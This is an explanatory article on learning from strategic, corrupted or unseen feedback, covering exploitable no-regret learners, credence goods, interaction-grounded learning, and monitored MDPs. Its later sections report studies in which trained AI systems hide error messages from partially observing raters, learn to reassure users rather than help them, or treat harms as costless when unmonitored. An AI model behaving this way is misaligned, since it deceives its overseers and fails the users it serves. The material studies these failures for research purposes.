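The buyer can protect himself by comparing his bids with those he would have made if his value had been lower. If he had stopped bidding at round 8,000 when his value was ½, as he did when it was ¼, he would have gained 500 instead of 0. Braverman and colleagues construct a learning method that also has low regret against these alternatives, and prove that a seller facing it can earn hardly more than by setting the best fixed price. The method resembles those that achieve low swap regret, except that the buyer considers swapping values instead of actions.

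A simpler rule, never bidding more than the item is worth, protects the buyer only partly. The seller can accept only bids of ½ for the first 4,000 rounds and then accept ¼ as well. When the buyer's value is 1, bidding ½ gains him ½ per round from the start, while bidding ¼ gains him ¾ per round, but only from round 4,001. The lower bid's total gain doesn't match the higher bid's until round 12,000, so he pays ½ throughout. The seller's revenue is 3,500, compared with 3,000 from a fixed price.

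These results are theorems about learning methods, not measurements of how often sellers do this. Braverman and colleagues cite Nekipelov and colleagues, who found that bidding on the search engine Bing was largely consistent with low regret. But as Cai and colleagues note, Nekipelov's team makes no claim about which methods the bidders used, so the study doesn't establish that those methods were mean-based.

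### How hard is it to exploit a learner?

The switching strategy is simple, but finding the best strategy may be very difficult. Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's task as steering the learner's past totals along a path, but left open how to compute the best one. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every efficient program falls short of the best strategy in some games by at least a fixed amount per round. This holds even if the program knows the learner's rule exactly and can randomize its actions.

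The result covers a wide class of mean-based learners but gives them little protection. It concerns finding a nearly optimal plan in the worst games, where the number of actions may grow with the number of rounds. An opponent can still profit a great deal from a crude plan, as in the switching game.

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent's profit is much smaller. The value of the game is what the opponent could guarantee itself against any player, and each unit it earns above that value adds a unit to the learner's regret. If the regret is sublinear, the profit therefore cannot grow linearly. The opponent can still make a smaller profit. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with penalty kicks, in which a goalkeeper leans towards the side that would have been best to cover so far and the kicker knows this rule.

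Suppose the kicker earns 1 if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and loses 1 if he dives the correct way. The goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01, which controls how strongly he reacts to past kicks. If the kicker picks sides at random, she earns 0 on average. If she alternates, each kick to the left raises his chance of diving left from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Her next kick, to the right, earns her 0.01 on average and returns him to even odds. After 10,000 kicks she is 50 ahead on average. Her gain is a small fraction of the 9,000 in the switching game, where the opponent's gain didn't have to come from the learner.

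The goalkeeper can't avoid this by changing the step size η. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), an opponent who alternates can gain an amount proportional to ηT in most games. A smaller step size reduces this gain but makes the learner slower to abandon bad actions. If any of the learner's actions are bad against the opponent's safest strategy, the opponent gains an amount proportional to 1/η just by continuing to play that strategy. Choosing η of order 1/√T balances the two losses, and the opponent's profit is then of order √T.

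Real learners often work from noisy estimates of past rewards and lower their step size over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* shows that under these conditions, the profit an opponent earns by waiting can stay below a fixed amount, however long the game lasts. An opponent who actively steers the learner can still earn a profit of order √T, for example when the step size falls as 1/√t and the errors have mean zero and finite variance. The opponent must know the learner's rule and have a good estimate of the learner's long-run average response, and that response must be exploitable.

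### Opponents who react

So far, the opponent's actions could have been fixed in advance. Many opponents instead respond to what the learner does, which makes ordinary regret an odd measure. As Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, regret compares the learner's results with what the learner would have achieved by secretly taking a different action while the opponent kept reacting to the original ones.

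Two shops set prices each day. If both charge a high price, each earns 3. If both charge a low price, each earns 1. If their prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 4 and the other earns 0. The second shop starts high and then copies whatever the first shop charged the day before. If the first shop always charges the low price, it earns 4 on the first day and 1 every day after. Against the second shop's actual prices, the low price was best every day, so the first shop has no regret. But if it had always charged the high price, the second shop would have charged it too, and the first shop would have earned 3 per day.

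Policy regret takes these reactions into account. It compares the learner's total with what it would have earned if it had taken one action from the start and the opponent had responded to that:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\ldots,a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$$

Here the reward r<sub>t</sub> may depend on every action up to round t. Over 1,000 days, the shop's policy regret is 3,000 − 1,003, or 1,997.

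Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Suppose there are two actions, and the opponent knows which one the learner is more likely to take first. If the learner starts with that action, the opponent sets the loss for both actions to 1 in every later round. Otherwise, the loss is always 0. The learner therefore has at least an even chance of losing 1 in every round after the first, because of a first choice it had no way of judging. Its ordinary regret is zero, since both actions have the same loss in each round.

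Learning is possible if the opponent's memory is short. The learner divides the rounds into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and treats the average result as a single observation. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, its reactions to the previous action affect only the first m rounds of each block. For a method whose ordinary regret over n rounds is at most R(n), blocks of length τ give policy regret of at most

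$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

If R(n) is √n, T is 1,000,000, m is 1 and each block has 100 rounds, the three terms are 10,000, 10,000 and 100. With the best block length, policy regret in a bandit problem grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>. Using blocks, the shop would discover the benefit of high prices, because its rival also charges the high price after the first day of a high-price block.

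Policy regret doesn't detect every kind of exploitation. In the switching game, the opponent plays Top and then Bottom whatever the learner does, so policy regret equals ordinary regret, which is zero. The opponent still exploits the learner, because it based its timetable on the learner's rule, which it knew before the game.

### An adviser who can tell when nobody will check

In all these examples the learner sees what its own actions earned, even if it draws the wrong conclusion. An opponent has more freedom if some outcomes stay hidden and the opponent knows which ones. Suppose a learner follows an adviser for 1,000 rounds. In 900 of them the stakes are 1, the learner sees the outcome, and the adviser is always right. In the other 100 the stakes are 50, the learner never sees the outcome, and the adviser recommends the worst action because he profits from it.

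The learner has zero observed regret but loses 5,000 of the 5,900 at stake. A method with low swap regret or low policy regret would do no better, because it can use only the observed rewards, and the adviser's recommendations are perfect in those rounds. As his record grows, the learner seems to have more reason to trust him. The adviser needs to be able to recognize the hidden rounds. If he gave the same 100 bad recommendations at random, about 90 would fall in observed rounds.

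Suppose the learner now checks each hidden round with probability 0.1. The adviser can't foresee which rounds it will check, and it dismisses him the first time it catches him. It still loses 50 in the round where it catches him. The chance that he is still there in the kth hidden round is 0.9<sup>k−1</sup>, so the expected loss is

$$50\sum_{k=1}^{100}0.9^{\,k-1}\approx 500$$

This is a tenth of the original loss. He would last about ten misleading rounds on average, so adding more hidden rounds would barely change the total. He can't get around this limit by misleading the learner less often. If he misleads it in only five rounds, the expected loss is about 205. In the earlier calculation, for a randomly evaluated fraction of decisions, the learner used the checks to improve its own choices, whereas here a single check is enough to end the relationship.

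If the adviser can foresee the checks, he can behave well in those rounds and mislead the learner in the other 90 or so, and the learner loses about 4,500. The result also depends on the stakes being spread over many rounds. If the whole 5,000 is at stake in one hidden decision, dismissing him afterwards doesn't recover any of the loss, so the learner would have to check his advice before acting on it.

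Dismissal after one error is also harsh on an honest adviser. If he is wrong in 5 per cent of the hidden rounds by accident, the checks have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one of his mistakes within the 100 rounds. A learner that tolerates a few errors will keep more honest advisers but lose more to a dishonest one before dismissing him.

### Strategic apple tasting

*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies the case where the people a learner judges want to influence the decision, and the learner sees outcomes only after accepting someone. For example, a lender announces a scoring rule with a cutoff. Each applicant then alters his features, such as his credit card balances, if a small enough change will get him accepted. The lender sees only the altered features.

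If the lender already knew the right score, it could keep the alterations from doing harm by raising the cutoff. Suppose it wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 0.6, and applicants can raise their scores by at most 0.1. If it sets the cutoff at 0.7, applicants with true scores between 0.6 and 0.7 can raise their scores to 0.7 and get their loans, while those below 0.6 can't reach the cutoff.

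Altered features make it harder for the lender to learn the right score. An accepted applicant with a reported score of exactly 0.7 may have had any true score from 0.6 to 0.7, so the lender can't tell which features the applicant's repayment is evidence about. An applicant who reports more than 0.7 had no reason to alter anything, assuming that applicants make no more effort than they need to. The main algorithm of Harris and colleagues learns only from applicants whose features are certain to be unaltered.

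Restricting the data in this way works only if enough applicants of every kind turn up. Harris and colleagues assume that applicants are drawn independently from one distribution and that no combination of features is too rare. They also assume that the reward is a linear function of the original features plus noise, so altering the features changes how an applicant looks but not how likely he is to repay. But a borrower who raises his score by paying off a debt may have become a better risk. Harris and colleagues measure regret against a demanding benchmark, the best rule the lender could have used if every applicant had told the truth.

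Under these assumptions, regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the bound includes a constant of about (1 − δ)<sup>−d</sup>, where d is the number of features and δ is the distance that applicants can move. If δ is 0.2, this constant is about 9 for ten features and about 70,000 for fifty. With fifty features and a million applicants, the bound is far more than the lender could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

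A cruder method avoids this constant. The lender accepts everyone for a fixed period, during which nobody has a reason to alter anything, and then uses what it has learned to set a rule with a raised cutoff. Its regret is of order d·T<sup>2/3</sup>. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million applicants give the following bounds:

| Features | Learning from unaltered cases | Accepting everyone first |
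|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,300 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 70 million | 500,000 |

Harris and colleagues also combine the two methods, so that the lender gets whichever bound is better without knowing in advance how many applicants will come.

These bounds no longer hold if an opponent chooses the applicants and their order. Harris and colleagues give another algorithm for that case, with regret of order T<sup>(d+1)/(d+2)</sup>. This is about 316,000 for ten features and a million applicants, and its growth gets closer to linear with more features. The number of rules the algorithm has to compare also grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm is practical only when there are few features.

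## What goes wrong when appearances stand in for outcomes?

Loan applicants who alter their features change what a lender sees before it decides. An expert such as a mechanic can also influence what a customer sees after the decision. If a car needs only oil and the mechanic replaces the engine, the car works again, and the owner has no reason to suspect that he wasted his money. The working car is a proxy signal, an observable quantity that the owner uses in place of an outcome he can't see.

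A car owner may never learn whether he needed the repair he paid for, even after the work is done. Economists call such repairs credence goods, a term Darby and Karni introduced in 1973. Medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city raise the same problem.

### Three ways to cheat a customer

In the standard model, from Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes both. The expert can cheat in three ways:

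| | Customer needs | Customer gets | Customer pays for | Problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | expensive | cheap | either | remains |
| Overtreatment | cheap | expensive | expensive | gone |
| Overcharging | cheap | cheap | expensive | gone |
| (Honest service) | expensive | expensive | expensive | gone |

The customer can detect only undertreatment from the result. In the other three rows, he has a working car and a large bill. If he can check what the mechanic did, he can detect overcharging, but overtreatment still looks like honest service. This is why people advise car owners to ask for the old part back. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and an owner who can tell whether it was broken can also detect overtreatment.

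Evidence on how often experts cheat is mostly indirect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. Unnecessary surgery would explain the difference, but so might differences in health or in attitudes to surgery. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

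### Prices that remove the incentive

Suppose half of all customers have the major problem. The treatments cost the mechanic 2 and 6, a working car is worth 10 to its owner, and each side gets 1.6 if they don't trade. The mechanic announces a whole-number price for each treatment, and the customer decides whether to come in. If the customer does, the mechanic finds the fault and chooses a treatment.

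Liability requires the expert to fix the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability requires her to charge only for the treatment she provided, which rules out overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that, given some further conditions, either rule alone is enough to make the market efficient.

With verifiability alone, the mechanic provides whichever treatment has the larger profit margin. The customer can work this out from her prices, and he comes in only if he expects to gain more than 1.6. These are the most profitable prices of each kind that he would accept:

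| Prices | Margins | What the mechanic provides | Customer's average gain | Mechanic's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | always the cheap treatment | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | always the expensive treatment | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | the treatment he needs | 2 | 4 |

She earns most by setting equal margins, which leave her no reason to lie. If h is the share of major problems, v is the value of a working car and Δc is the difference in cost between the treatments, the average waste per customer is

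$$h\,(v-\Delta c)\ \text{ from always undertreating,}\qquad (1-h)\,\Delta c\ \text{ from always overtreating}$$

Here that is 3 and 2. Customers expect the waste and will pay that much less, so the mechanic bears the loss herself.

With liability alone, she provides the right treatment, since overtreating would only raise her costs, but she always charges for the expensive one. The customer expects this and accepts a price of up to 8, which is also what he pays on average under the honest prices of 6 and 10. The half of customers with a minor problem get a false bill and pay 2 more than under the honest prices, while the other half pay 2 less. With neither rule, she would always provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The customer would pay at most 3 for that, which leaves her a profit of 1, so the two don't trade.

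The customer in this model never learns whether he needed the repair. He trusts the mechanic because he knows what she earns from each treatment, so he relies on prior knowledge instead of feedback. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that customers knowing experts' costs is a very strong assumption. They also assume that all customers are alike, that a customer can't leave after the diagnosis, and that an expert who earns the same either way chooses the right treatment.

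### Credence goods in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions on 936 students with the costs and values used above. They varied liability, verifiability, reputation and competition separately, which gave 16 versions of the market. In each group, four sellers and four customers traded for 16 rounds. Customers saw their own payoff after each round, so they could detect undertreatment.

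Without reputation or competition, the results were as follows. Each fraud rate counts only trades in which that kind of fraud was possible:

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | ruled out | 75% | ruled out |
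| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, while verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. In theory, sellers with verifiable treatments should set equal margins, but they did so only about 4 per cent of the time. About 95 per cent of their prices made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common pair of prices, 6 and 8, looks fair because it would divide the gains evenly if sellers were honest, but it rewards undertreatment.

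Customers were slow to react. Without liability they earned about 1 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying away. Part of the reason is that a customer with a minor problem can't be undertreated, so half the time he gets no evidence about the seller's honesty. Also, even with neither liability nor verifiability, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

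In the versions with reputation, customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. When neither rule applied, this reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent, but undertreatment stayed above 50 per cent. Competition, which let customers choose among the four sellers, lowered prices by about two units and increased trade. But it did not make the market more efficient when neither rule applied, because sellers still undertreated 73 per cent of the customers who needed the expensive treatment.

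When customers could verify the treatment, reputation and competition together reduced undertreatment from 60 to 36 per cent but raised overtreatment from 5 to 19 per cent. Sellers who want customers to come back have a reason to avoid undertreatment, the one fault customers can see, although the experiment didn't test whether this was their motive.

### Reviews that encourage overtreatment

A public record of results can have the same effect. *Credence goods, consumer feedback and (in)efficiency* (Ayouni and Lanzi, 2024) models customers who visit a single expert one after another. Her diagnosis may fail to show whether a problem is minor or major. Each customer reports which treatment he received and whether it worked, and later customers use these reports to judge how informative her diagnoses are. Ayouni and Lanzi find that when a diagnosis fails, the expert provides the expensive treatment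 even if a major problem is unlikely, which she wouldn't do without the reports.

An invented case shows why this is wasteful and why she might do it. Suppose one customer in ten has the major problem, and the costs and values are the same as before. If the diagnosis fails, the cheap treatment produces 9 in value on average at a cost of 2, for a net gain of 7. The expensive one produces 10 at a cost of 6, for a net gain of 4. But one cheap treatment in ten fails, and the review then shows everyone that she misjudged the case. The expensive treatment always works, so its review is identical to one for a correctly diagnosed major problem.

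The result is a theorem about one kind of market, so it doesn't show that reviews usually do harm. Customers' reports can work well as a basis for payment. According to the University of Nottingham (2016), Bester and Dahm studied contracts in which payment depends only on the customer's report. If the cheap treatment fails, the expert later provides the expensive one. They show that such contracts can always achieve the efficient result if delay doesn't matter, but this becomes harder as delay matters more.

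### Learning from reactions

A computer program can also learn from its users' reactions when it never sees whether it helped them. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) analyses a learner that observes a situation, takes an action and then sees a reaction, such as a gesture or a pattern of brain activity. The learner never observes its reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it isn't told which reactions mean success.

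They prove that it can still learn under three assumptions. The reaction must contain information about the reward. It must depend on the situation and the action only through the reward. Actions chosen at random must usually fail.

The learner looks for a decoder ψ, which gives each reaction a score between 0 and 1, together with a policy π that earns high scores. It compares the policy's average score with that of random actions. If V(π) is the policy's true success rate and V<sub>ψ</sub>(π) is its average score, the second assumption implies

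$$V_\psi(\pi)-V_\psi(\pi_{\text{rand}})=\big[V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{rand}})\big]\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid r=0]\big)$$

For example, suppose a smart speaker's user smiles after 80 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures. Random answers that succeed 10 per cent of the time would get smiles 35 per cent of the time, and a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would get smiles 60 per cent of the time. The 25-point difference in smiles is half the 50-point difference in success. This ratio is the same for any two policies, so ranking policies by smiles also ranks them by success, even if we don't know how often the user smiles after a success.

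The third assumption prevents the speaker from getting the meaning backwards and treating a smile as a sign of failure. Suppose each question has ten possible answers and one is right. If the speaker reads smiles as success and always answers correctly, its average score is 0.45 above that of random answers. If it reads smiles as failure and always answers wrongly, its average score is only 0.05 above, because random answers are already wrong nine times in ten. The speaker therefore picks the first interpretation. With only two possible answers, both interpretations score 0.25 above random, and no amount of data can show which is right.

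Under these assumptions, regret grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>, as in the hard games of partial monitoring. The speaker has to answer at random in some rounds, and in more rounds if reactions are only weakly related to success.

The second assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose one way of answering is so reassuring that the user smiles 90 per cent of the time, although it succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. It then ranks higher by smiles than the policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Because the action now affects the reaction directly, the speaker learns to reassure rather than help.

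Later versions let the reaction depend on more than the reward. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets it depend on the action too, but not on the situation. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the reaction vary from user to user and covers tasks with several steps, such as a conversation with a chatbot. Its algorithm has regret of order T<sup>3/4</sup> over T conversations, which is about 32,000 for a million conversations if we ignore constants.

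In exchange, they assume that someone who knows how to read a user can work out the reward exactly from that user's reaction. They also assume that once the user, conversation and reward are fixed, the reaction doesn't depend on the final answer, so the reassuring speaker would break this method too. Some conversations may end in a state where every answer is equally good or bad. The designer then has to supply the value of that state, because the reactions can't show whether all the answers succeed or all fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the value to zero for states where a chatbot can only say that it doesn't know.

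Users may also not react at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that silence isn't evidence of dissatisfaction, and that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction. For example, a funny answer might please 40 per cent of users, of whom one in ten clicks a button to say so. A dull but useful answer might please 90 per cent, of whom one in fifty clicks. The funny answer then gets 40 clicks per 1,000 users and the useful one gets 18. This is the selective labels problem again, made harder because nobody records a definite failure.

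### When the observed reward is wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that observe a reward that may be false in some states, for instance because a sensor is faulty or the agent can interfere with it. They prove that if any combination of true rewards and false readings is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The two-world argument applies because worlds with opposite true rewards can produce identical readings.

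Learning becomes possible if only a limited number of states give false readings and the agent can also check each state's reward from other states. If at most two states are unreliable and five states report on the same reward, at least three reports are correct, so the agent can trust the majority. In general, the agent needs 2q + 1 reports to allow for up to q unreliable states. This setup is a feedback graph in which some of the arrows may carry false information.

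If the agent can't cross-check, it can reduce the damage by choosing at random among states with high readings instead of going to the highest. Suppose there are 10,000 states with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 of them falsely show a reward of 1. An agent that goes to the state with the highest reading and stays there may end up in one of the 100 and earn nothing. Suppose it instead picks at random among the roughly 1,000 states with a reading of at least 0.9. At most about one in ten of these is false, and the others are worth at least 0.9, so it can expect to earn at least about 0.81 per round. This protection requires many good states and few false ones.

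### Raters who see only part of the work

Developers often train AI systems by having human raters compare outputs, then making outputs like the preferred ones more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if the raters see only part of what the system did and judge it by the average result they would expect from what they see.

For a policy π, let J(π) be its true average value. Let E<sup>+</sup>(π) be the average amount by which raters overestimate its results, and E<sup>−</sup>(π) the average amount by which they underestimate them. The value that the raters perceive, which is what the training maximizes, is then

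$$J_{\text{seen}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

Suppose a program installs software, and the raters see only a log of its work:

| Program | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Value that raters perceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 80 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| Hides error messages | 70 | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Spends time on a detailed log | 77 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Training on these ratings selects the program that hides its errors or, if hiding them is impossible, the one that writes a detailed log, even though the log isn't worth the time it takes. Neither result requires the system to intend to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues prove that training in their model can go wrong in only these two ways: if it produces a policy worse than the best one, raters either overestimate that policy more than the best one or underestimate it less. This follows from the equation, because a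 worse policy can look at least as good only if one of the two errors changes in its favour.

The developers could try to correct the ratings by modelling what the raters saw and believed. Lang and colleagues show that this helps in some cases, but that several reward functions may still fit all the ratings. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats this ambiguity as a general feature of learning rewards from feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons. Each kind of feedback leaves a set of equally plausible rewards, so it may only partially identify the true reward.

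### Customers who are grateful for failures

Lang and colleagues proved a theorem about ideal training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran an experiment on a similar problem with language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each model worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge had access to the true outcomes, while another was a separate language model that read only the customer's request and reaction.

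In the first tests, the models bought products in a simulated online shop whose customers knew whether a purchase was right. An early version of the judge scored politeness as approval. In one case the model bought nothing, the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the highest score. In three of the five training runs with this judge, the models almost stopped buying anything after the first night.

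Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, while the earlier version misread 15.8 per cent. With the new judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on true outcomes. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from had failed. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but that may not explain the drop, because runs that learned from even fewer kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier test.

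Reading customers' reactions more accurately can't help if the customers are mistaken about the outcome. In the last experiment, the models handled customer service for an airline and a shop. Success depended on changes to a database that the customers couldn't see. One customer asked the model to cancel all his flights. The model failed to do so, but he thanked it and said that was all he needed. The judge understood such reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures.

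After 30 days, the models took a test on new tasks from both areas and from telecoms, which they had never practised:

| Model and judge | All tasks | Airline | Shop | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, customer reactions | 23% → 4% | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 1.7 billion, true outcomes | 23% → 13% | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 0.6 billion, customer reactions | 21% → 15% | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |
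| 0.6 billion, true outcomes | 21% → 13% | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |

In one run with the larger model and customer reactions, success in daily practice fell from 17 per cent in the first five days to under 1 per cent in days 21 to 25. The model's conversations also grew longer, from about 15 turns to 22.

That fall comes from a single run, and it is hard to say how much of the general decline was due to false lessons. The larger model also lost ten points when it learned from true outcomes, perhaps because about three quarters of its lessons came from the airline. If it would have lost those ten points in the runs with customer reactions too, false lessons account for only the other nine points it lost there. With three runs for each judge, the final gap between 4 and 13 per cent isn't statistically significant. The smaller model even did slightly better with customer reactions than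 with true outcomes.

Kongsilp also did not test a model that worked on these tasks for 30 days without learning, so some of the change may be noise. Before any training, the larger model scored 18 per cent on shop tasks in one set of tests and 11 per cent in another, so changes of less than about 10 points mean little. The clearest difference is on airline tasks, where all three runs with true outcomes ended at 35 per cent and the runs with customer reactions ended at 6, 0 and 0 per cent. All the customers were simulated, and much larger models might behave differently.

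The online shop gives better evidence that false lessons do harm. In seven of the 20 runs where a judge read the customers' reactions, the model trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or less. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the exception never accepted a lesson. All the runs started at about the same level, so earlier decline can't explain the difference. Across 97 runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons also tended to have lower final scores, but that correlation is partly circular because a collapsed model has only failures to learn from.

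In the customer-service experiment, the judge could recover the customers' satisfaction but not the state of the database, because the customers didn't know it. Interaction-grounded learning would have the same limit, since it recovers whatever the reactions are about. Kongsilp recommends learning from a customer's verdict only if the customer could check the result, and suggests using later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking, to detect failures that customers missed. Such evidence comes late, and some failures never lead to an event the system can observe.

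## How should an agent act if some rewards can never be seen?

A customer-service program can't learn from a failed cancellation that neither it nor the customer notices. An agent that acts over many steps can sometimes get around this problem by first bringing about a situation in which it will see its reward. If no such situation exists, it has to decide what to assume about the rewards it will never see.

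### Environments with a monitor

The standard model of an agent that acts over many steps is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The state and action determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, giving each step's reward γ times the weight of the one before. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

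This model assumes that the agent sees every reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption by adding a monitor. The environment still produces a reward after every action, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or only a blank. The paper's example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad.

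The monitor has states of its own, such as on and off, and the agent can change them, for example by pressing a button. It also has its own reward, which is usually a cost for being on. The agent tries to maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(r^{E}_t+r^{M}_t\big)$$

where r<sup>E</sup> is the environment's reward, whether or not the agent sees it, and r<sup>M</sup> is the monitor's reward, which the agent always sees.

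*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested three ways to handle unseen rewards on a simulated robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 0.2 each time it asks to be monitored. The best policy is to water the plants and, once the robot has learned how, never to ask. The program that came close to this policy estimated each reward from the ones it had seen, and used the estimate when a reward was unseen. A program that counted unseen rewards as zero never stopped asking, because watering a plant seemed to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. The same rule would make a spill seem harmless whenever the robot was unmonitored. A program that skipped unseen rewards learned only from monitored steps, and kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

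### Why optimism fails

An agent can estimate rewards well only if it explores enough to see them. The usual rule for exploration is optimism, in which the agent starts with estimates that are too high and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the agent lowers the estimate and tries something else.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and the agent starts next to the small one, expecting each to be worth 10. If it can see its rewards, it takes the small coin, learns that it is worth only 0.1, and heads for the other.

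Now suppose the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, and monitoring subtracts 1 from its reward at each step. It takes the small coin without pressing the button and doesn't see the reward, so its estimate of the coin's value stays at 10. Since it expects either coin to be worth 10, it keeps taking the small one, which is closer. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pressing the button, because the agent earns the reward even if it doesn't see it. But the agent can learn this only by pressing the button at least once, and pressing never looks like the best action. Pressing the button is therefore like the revealing action in the hard games of partial monitoring.

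Many optimistic methods add a bonus of β/√N to an action's average observed reward, where N is the number of times the agent has seen that action's reward and β is a constant. After 100 observations, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. If the agent never sees the reward, N doesn't grow and the bonus doesn't shrink, so the agent may keep returning to the same action forever.

Other common methods have the same weakness. In posterior sampling, the agent randomly picks one of the worlds that fit its evidence, then acts as if that world were real. It never presses the button either, because pressing is a waste in all of those worlds.

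### Exploring without relying on rewards

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling's solution is to keep exploration separate from the estimates of reward. At each step t, their agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, and computes

$$\beta_t=\frac{\log t}{N_t}$$

where N<sub>t</sub> is the number of times it has tried that combination. If β<sub>t</sub> is above a fixed threshold, the agent goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated reward. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, it has to try everything 10 times by step 10,000, but only 14 times by step 1,000,000. Pressing the button is one of the actions it has to try, so it presses the button whether or not that seems worthwhile.

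The agent also has to learn how to reach each combination, so it uses an artificial reward of 1 for getting there and 0 otherwise. It can always see this reward, so its exploration isn't disturbed when the monitor shows no reward.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the share of time the agent spends exploring falls to zero. If there are K combinations, the agent needs at most D steps on average to reach any of them, and the threshold is b, then the expected share by step t is less than

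$$\frac{K D}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{b}+1\right)$$

With 100 combinations, a D of 20 and a threshold of 1, this limit is about 25 per cent at step 100,000 and 3 per cent at step 1,000,000. The agent's behavior then converges to the optimal policy, provided that there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every reward is visible in at least some circumstances.

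To test the method, Parisi and colleagues built small grid worlds in which the agent should collect a coin worth 1 and ignore distracting coins worth 0.1. Some grids contain hazards, such as toxic clouds that cost 10 or quicksand that traps the agent. They combined the grids with five monitors, as well as with full visibility:

| Monitor | When the agent sees its reward |
|---|---|
| Random | half the time, for any reward other than zero |
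| Ask | whenever it pays 0.2 |
| Button | while monitoring is on, at 0.2 per step |
| Many experts | when it pays 0.2 to ask the one expert who happens to be available |
| Level up | after a correct sequence of actions costing 0.2 each; an error resets the sequence |

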